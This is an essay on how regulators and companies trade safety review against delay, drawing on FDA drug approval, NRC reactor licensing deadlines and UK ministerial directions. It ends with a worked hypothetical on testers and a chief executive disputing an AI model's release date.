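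Wardell estimated that one heart drug, the beta-blocker practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But other beta-blockers did save lives, and the FDA approved no beta-blocker for heart attack survivors until 1981. The FDA's defenders also replied that many of the missing drugs would not have worked, and that new drugs had become rarer in other countries too.

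AIDS made the argument urgent. In October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters organised by the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Many of them expected to die before the usual trials finished. Some activists later became more cautious. In 1993, a large European trial found that starting the drug AZT before symptoms appeared brought no lasting benefit. In 1994, the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a larger trial of another drug, saquinavir, before approving it.

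### The cost of a nuclear licence

Critics make a similar case against the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. According to the presidential order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete. Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for billing applicants by the hour and for guarding against remote risks without weighing the pollution from other sources of energy. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application. It applied at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023.

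Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists attributes the lack of reactor construction to cheap natural gas and scarce finance (Camacho, 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). The two completed reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, largely support his explanation. The NRC took about four years to license them, but construction ran about seven years late and the cost rose from $14 billion to more than $30 billion. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project ten months after the certification because the expected price of its electricity had risen. Slow licensing may still have discouraged an unknowable number of investors from applying.

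### Deadlines with a clock that stops

A review deadline is unfair to reviewers if the applicant uses up the time by sending incomplete evidence. This is why the European Medicines Agency, which has 210 days to assess a drug, stops the clock while the company answers its questions. The FDA can refuse an incomplete application within 60 days. It can also extend its review by three months if the company submits a major new analysis late in the process.

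Reviewers who can stop the clock could abuse that power by asking a trivial question whenever they are about to miss a deadline. But if only the applicant could stop it, reviewers might have to decide without a crucial test. One solution is to let reviewers stop the clock only if they name the missing evidence and explain how it could change their decision. An applicant who disagrees could appeal to someone outside the review team, who would have a week to rule. The agency would publish both the time on the clock and the total time including stops, so that frequent stops could not hide how long a review took.

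The nuclear order is stricter. It allows the clock to stop only for "applicant failure", but does not say who decides whether an applicant has failed. It also does not clearly cover delays that the applicant did not cause. For example, if another reactor develops an unexpected fault in the last month of a review, the reviewers may need time to check whether the applicant's design has the same weakness. Without a pause, they would have to refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or approve it without knowing. The studies of drug-review deadlines give some reason to worry that they would choose the last option.

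### Stopping rules written in advance

Medical researchers have well-developed rules for when to stop a trial. If they test a useless drug and check the results once, using the common 5% standard, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If they check five times and stop at the first good result, the chance is about 14%. Researchers therefore fix the number of checks beforehand and demand much stronger evidence at the early ones. An independent committee, rather than the company, sees the interim results, so the company cannot stop the trial when they happen to look good.

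Safety testers can make the opposite mistake and delay a safe product. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly safe product will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Testers who can keep adding tests will therefore usually find a reason to wait.

A stopping rule for safety tests would list the planned tests, the results that would prevent a release and the extra time allowed for an ambiguous result. It would prevent the overseer from relaxing the standard after a failure, and the testers from adding tests just because the planned ones had left them uneasy. If something unexpected happens, such as an AI model showing an ability that nobody planned to test, either side should be able to propose a change to the rule, provided they record which results they have already seen and someone who answers to neither side approves the change.

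### Conditional release and unfinished promises

An agency can also allow a product to be released to some people, or for a limited time, while testing continues. In 1992, partly in response to AIDS activists, the FDA created accelerated approval. Under it, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, if it promises a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

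Companies have often been slow to keep these promises. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 applications approved this way still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. A 2024 study in JAMA followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. Later trials had confirmed a benefit for 43% of them, yet the FDA had given full approval to 63%. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the American market from 2011 until 2023, although a trial had found by 2019 that it did not work.

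A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from finishing a trial that might end its sales. Congress reduced the problem in 2022 by letting the FDA require the trial to be under way before approval. An approval that expired on a fixed date would give the company a stronger incentive to finish, though patients doing well on the drug might lose it because its maker was late. Expiry dates would be easier to apply to an AI model, provided the company has not published the model's parameters.

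### Signed and published overrides

British ministers already work under a rule for overriding specialists on public spending. A senior civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If that official thinks a minister's plan is unworkable or poor value, they must ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official carries out the plan. The department normally publishes the exchange and sends it to the national auditor.

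In 2015, ministers used such a direction to give £3 million to the charity Kids Company against an official's advice, and the charity closed within a week of receiving it. In July 2020, the head of the tax authority could not confirm that subsidising restaurant meals during the pandemic would be good value. The finance minister issued a direction, and the scheme began less than a month later. The rule left both decisions with ministers and made them traceable, without causing much delay.

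For a safety decision, the testers would first file a dated copy of their finding with someone the overseer does not control, such as a board committee or a regulator. The overseer would then sign a separate document stating which recommendation they reject and why. The overseer could still make the decision but could not change the finding. A signature without reasons is not enough. The FDA official who cleared the Menaflex knee implant signed a memorandum that did not answer the reviewers' objections.

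Publication may also tempt testers to soften a finding so that their boss won't have to override it publicly. Setting the release standard in advance would help, because testers would then report whether the product met it instead of choosing how strongly to object.

### Putting a price on delay

These rules don't determine how much evidence is worth waiting for. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate this for drug trials. A regulator can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does, and stricter standards make the first mistake rarer but the second more common. By convention, trials are designed so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing.

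A simplified version of the calculation shows what that convention implies. Suppose that half of all the drugs in trials work. The expected harm per trial is then

½αA + ½βR

where α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes, A is the harm from approving it, β is the chance that a working drug fails and R is the harm from rejecting it. Lowering α raises β, and the best standard is the one that minimises the total. In a trial that would detect a working drug 90% of the time at the 2.5% standard, that standard is best only if A is about three times R. If rejecting a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, the best standard is about 18%. If approving a useless one does ten times as much harm, it is about 1%.

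Isakov and colleagues estimated the two harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no existing therapy, the best standard was 23.9% to 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%. By this calculation, the FDA's usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. In another model, described by UCLA Anderson Review, the best standard for HIV drugs was 6.3%.

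Commentary published by FEE, which favours free markets, used the earlier version of the study to argue that the FDA is often dramatically too conservative. A BMJ blog post called a looser standard for pancreatic cancer a bad idea, while accepting that some dying patients would take the risk. The study's result also depends heavily on how many drugs work. With a standard of 25%, about 20% of approved drugs would be useless if half the drugs in trials work, and about 70% if only one in ten works. Patients given a useless drug would suffer side effects for no benefit and might miss a better trial.

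Choosing values for A and R still requires judgment, but the method makes both sides state the values they use. A reviewer who asks for another year must say how much harm the wait will do, and a minister who refuses must say how much harm a mistake would do.

### Fixed deadlines at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

President Trump's May 2025 order tests one of these remedies, the deadline, on a large scale. It gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can recover, so the agency loses money if it takes too long. It also directed the NRC to cut staff and to rewrite its regulations within 18 months.

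The NRC has since issued three important construction permits on time or early. The figures for the first come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes nuclear energy. Those for the other two come from World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) and *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

| Project | Permit issued | Scheduled review | Actual review |
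|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | March 2026 | 27 months | 18 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | September 2026 | 18 months | 14 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | November 2026 | 18 months | 18 months |

These times depend on which start date is used. Long Mott's developer applied in March 2025, more than 19 months before it got the permit. TerraPower applied in March 2024, over a year before the order, so the order cannot explain all of that improvement. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance credits disciplined project management and clear communication. The head of the company that designed Long Mott's reactors also credited reforms that Congress had passed over six years.

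The permits also cover only construction. The companies need a separate licence to load fuel, so some of the hardest safety questions may still be unresolved. By then the companies will have spent heavily, and the order directs the NRC to set stringent thresholds for requiring design changes once construction has begun. Clinch River's owner has announced no construction date, and Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not decided whether to build. So it is too early to say whether faster licensing will produce more reactors or whether it has missed a hazard.

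Some of the changes save time without giving up evidence. Hearings on contested applications used to start only after NRC staff had finished their technical review. They will now start as soon as practicable after the agency accepts an objection for hearing, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

Other changes reduce the amount of checking. The NRC has limited reviews by its independent committee of reactor experts to novel and safety-significant issues, a change the committee's chairman supports (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). ProPublica, citing CNN, reports that draft rules also included a 56% cut in inspection time for emergency preparedness.

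The FDA's 1992 deadlines came with money for more reviewers, whereas the NRC has lost staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, an audit for Congress published in September 2026, found a net loss of about 500 employees in the two years to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The NRC had used only one of the three new powers Congress had given it to attract and keep staff, paying 18 people bonuses totalling $335,000. ProPublica found that the NRC hired almost 350 people in President Biden's final year but fewer than 60 in the year after Trump returned to office. If the remaining staff are meeting the deadlines partly by postponing other work, the permit dates will not show it.

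The NRC is behind schedule in rewriting its regulations. Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* reports that the agency normally handles three to six new rules a year and had 33 in progress in May 2026. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "We are not rushing our work," but conceded that some rules would miss the 18-month target. He attributed part of the delay to the White House office that reviews draft rules. In September he expected the work to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Camacho found that a fusion energy rule the commissioners were ready to publish in May 2025 was still at the White House the following February. EO 14300 sets deadlines for the NRC but not for the White House's review.

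That review also keeps the public from seeing where the White House overrode the specialists. The NRC and the White House must agree on a draft rule before it is made public, and the president decides if they can't agree. Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told a meeting, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to records that ProPublica reviewed.

Officials told ProPublica that some staff were afraid to disagree for fear of losing their jobs. The officials spoke anonymously, and their accounts do not show how many people kept quiet. The NRC has formal dissent procedures, so its files may hold better evidence. In September 2026, two senior Democrats on the appropriations committees, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked for every formal staff objection to the rewrites and the managers' replies. Their letter, released by the Senate Appropriations Committee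 (2026), also asked what results would make the NRC restore a requirement it had dropped. If the agency named those results now, it could not easily explain them away later.

### A disputed AI release

Suppose an AI company gives its testers four weeks with a new model that can use computers by itself. Before the tests begin, the testers and the chief executive agree on 40 scenarios in which the model might attack an outside system, and on what counts as a serious failure. After four weeks, the testers have finished 25 scenarios and found no serious failure. They ask for three more weeks, but the chief executive wants to launch on Monday.

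The testers must write down which scenarios remain, why they are late and what they expect to find. If the company cut off their access for a week, that week should not have counted toward their testing time, and they are owed it. Otherwise they have to justify all three. They estimate an 8% chance that the remaining scenarios will reveal a serious hazard, and $1 billion in harm from releasing a model with that hazard. On those figures, waiting would prevent $80 million of expected harm.

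When refusing the delay, the chief executive must state its cost. The company estimates that three weeks without the model would cost users $60 million. Not all sales lost to a rival count towards this, because those customers still get a similar product. The chief executive also thinks that the remaining scenarios closely resemble the finished ones, and puts the chance of a hazard at 4%. At that probability, waiting would prevent an expected $40 million of harm, which is less than it would cost. The two sides disagree only about the probability of a hazard, and waiting is worthwhile if it is above 6%.

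The chief executive may launch the model but may not edit the testers' request. Under the rules for conditional release, the model first goes to 50 business customers, who lose access after three weeks unless the testers have finished the other 15 scenarios. The board's safety committee can extend that deadline but must publish its reason.

| Document | Author | Who sees it | What could show that it was wrong |
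|---|---|---|---|
| Testing plan | Testers and chief executive | Board committee, before testing starts | The model does serious harm in a way that no scenario covered |
| Request for three weeks | Testers | Chief executive and committee at once; the public at launch | The remaining scenarios take six days, or only repeat earlier results |
| Refusal | Chief executive | Testers and committee before launch; the public at launch | The remaining scenarios reveal a hazard that the finished ones could not have, or users would have lost far less than $60 million |
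| Final results | Testers | Chief executive and committee at once; the public within three weeks | Outside testers repeat the scenarios and get different results |

The public versions leave out details that would help an attacker, but a government tester such as UK AISI gets the full documents.

If the last 15 scenarios reveal a serious hazard, the committee ends the customers' access, and anyone can read that the testers had asked to wait. The finding would still be weak evidence about who estimated the risk better, because it is only twice as likely under the testers' estimate of 8% as under the chief executive's 4%. A clean result would be even weaker evidence, since both sides expected one. The committee would need about 200 similar predictions to tell the two estimates apart reliably, and few companies will ever make that many.

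The committee can check the reasons much sooner. If the hazard appears in a scenario unlike any that the testers had finished, the chief executive was wrong to call the remaining tests repetitive, and the committee should be slower to accept that argument next time. If the testers finish all 15 scenarios in six days, they must explain why they asked for three weeks.
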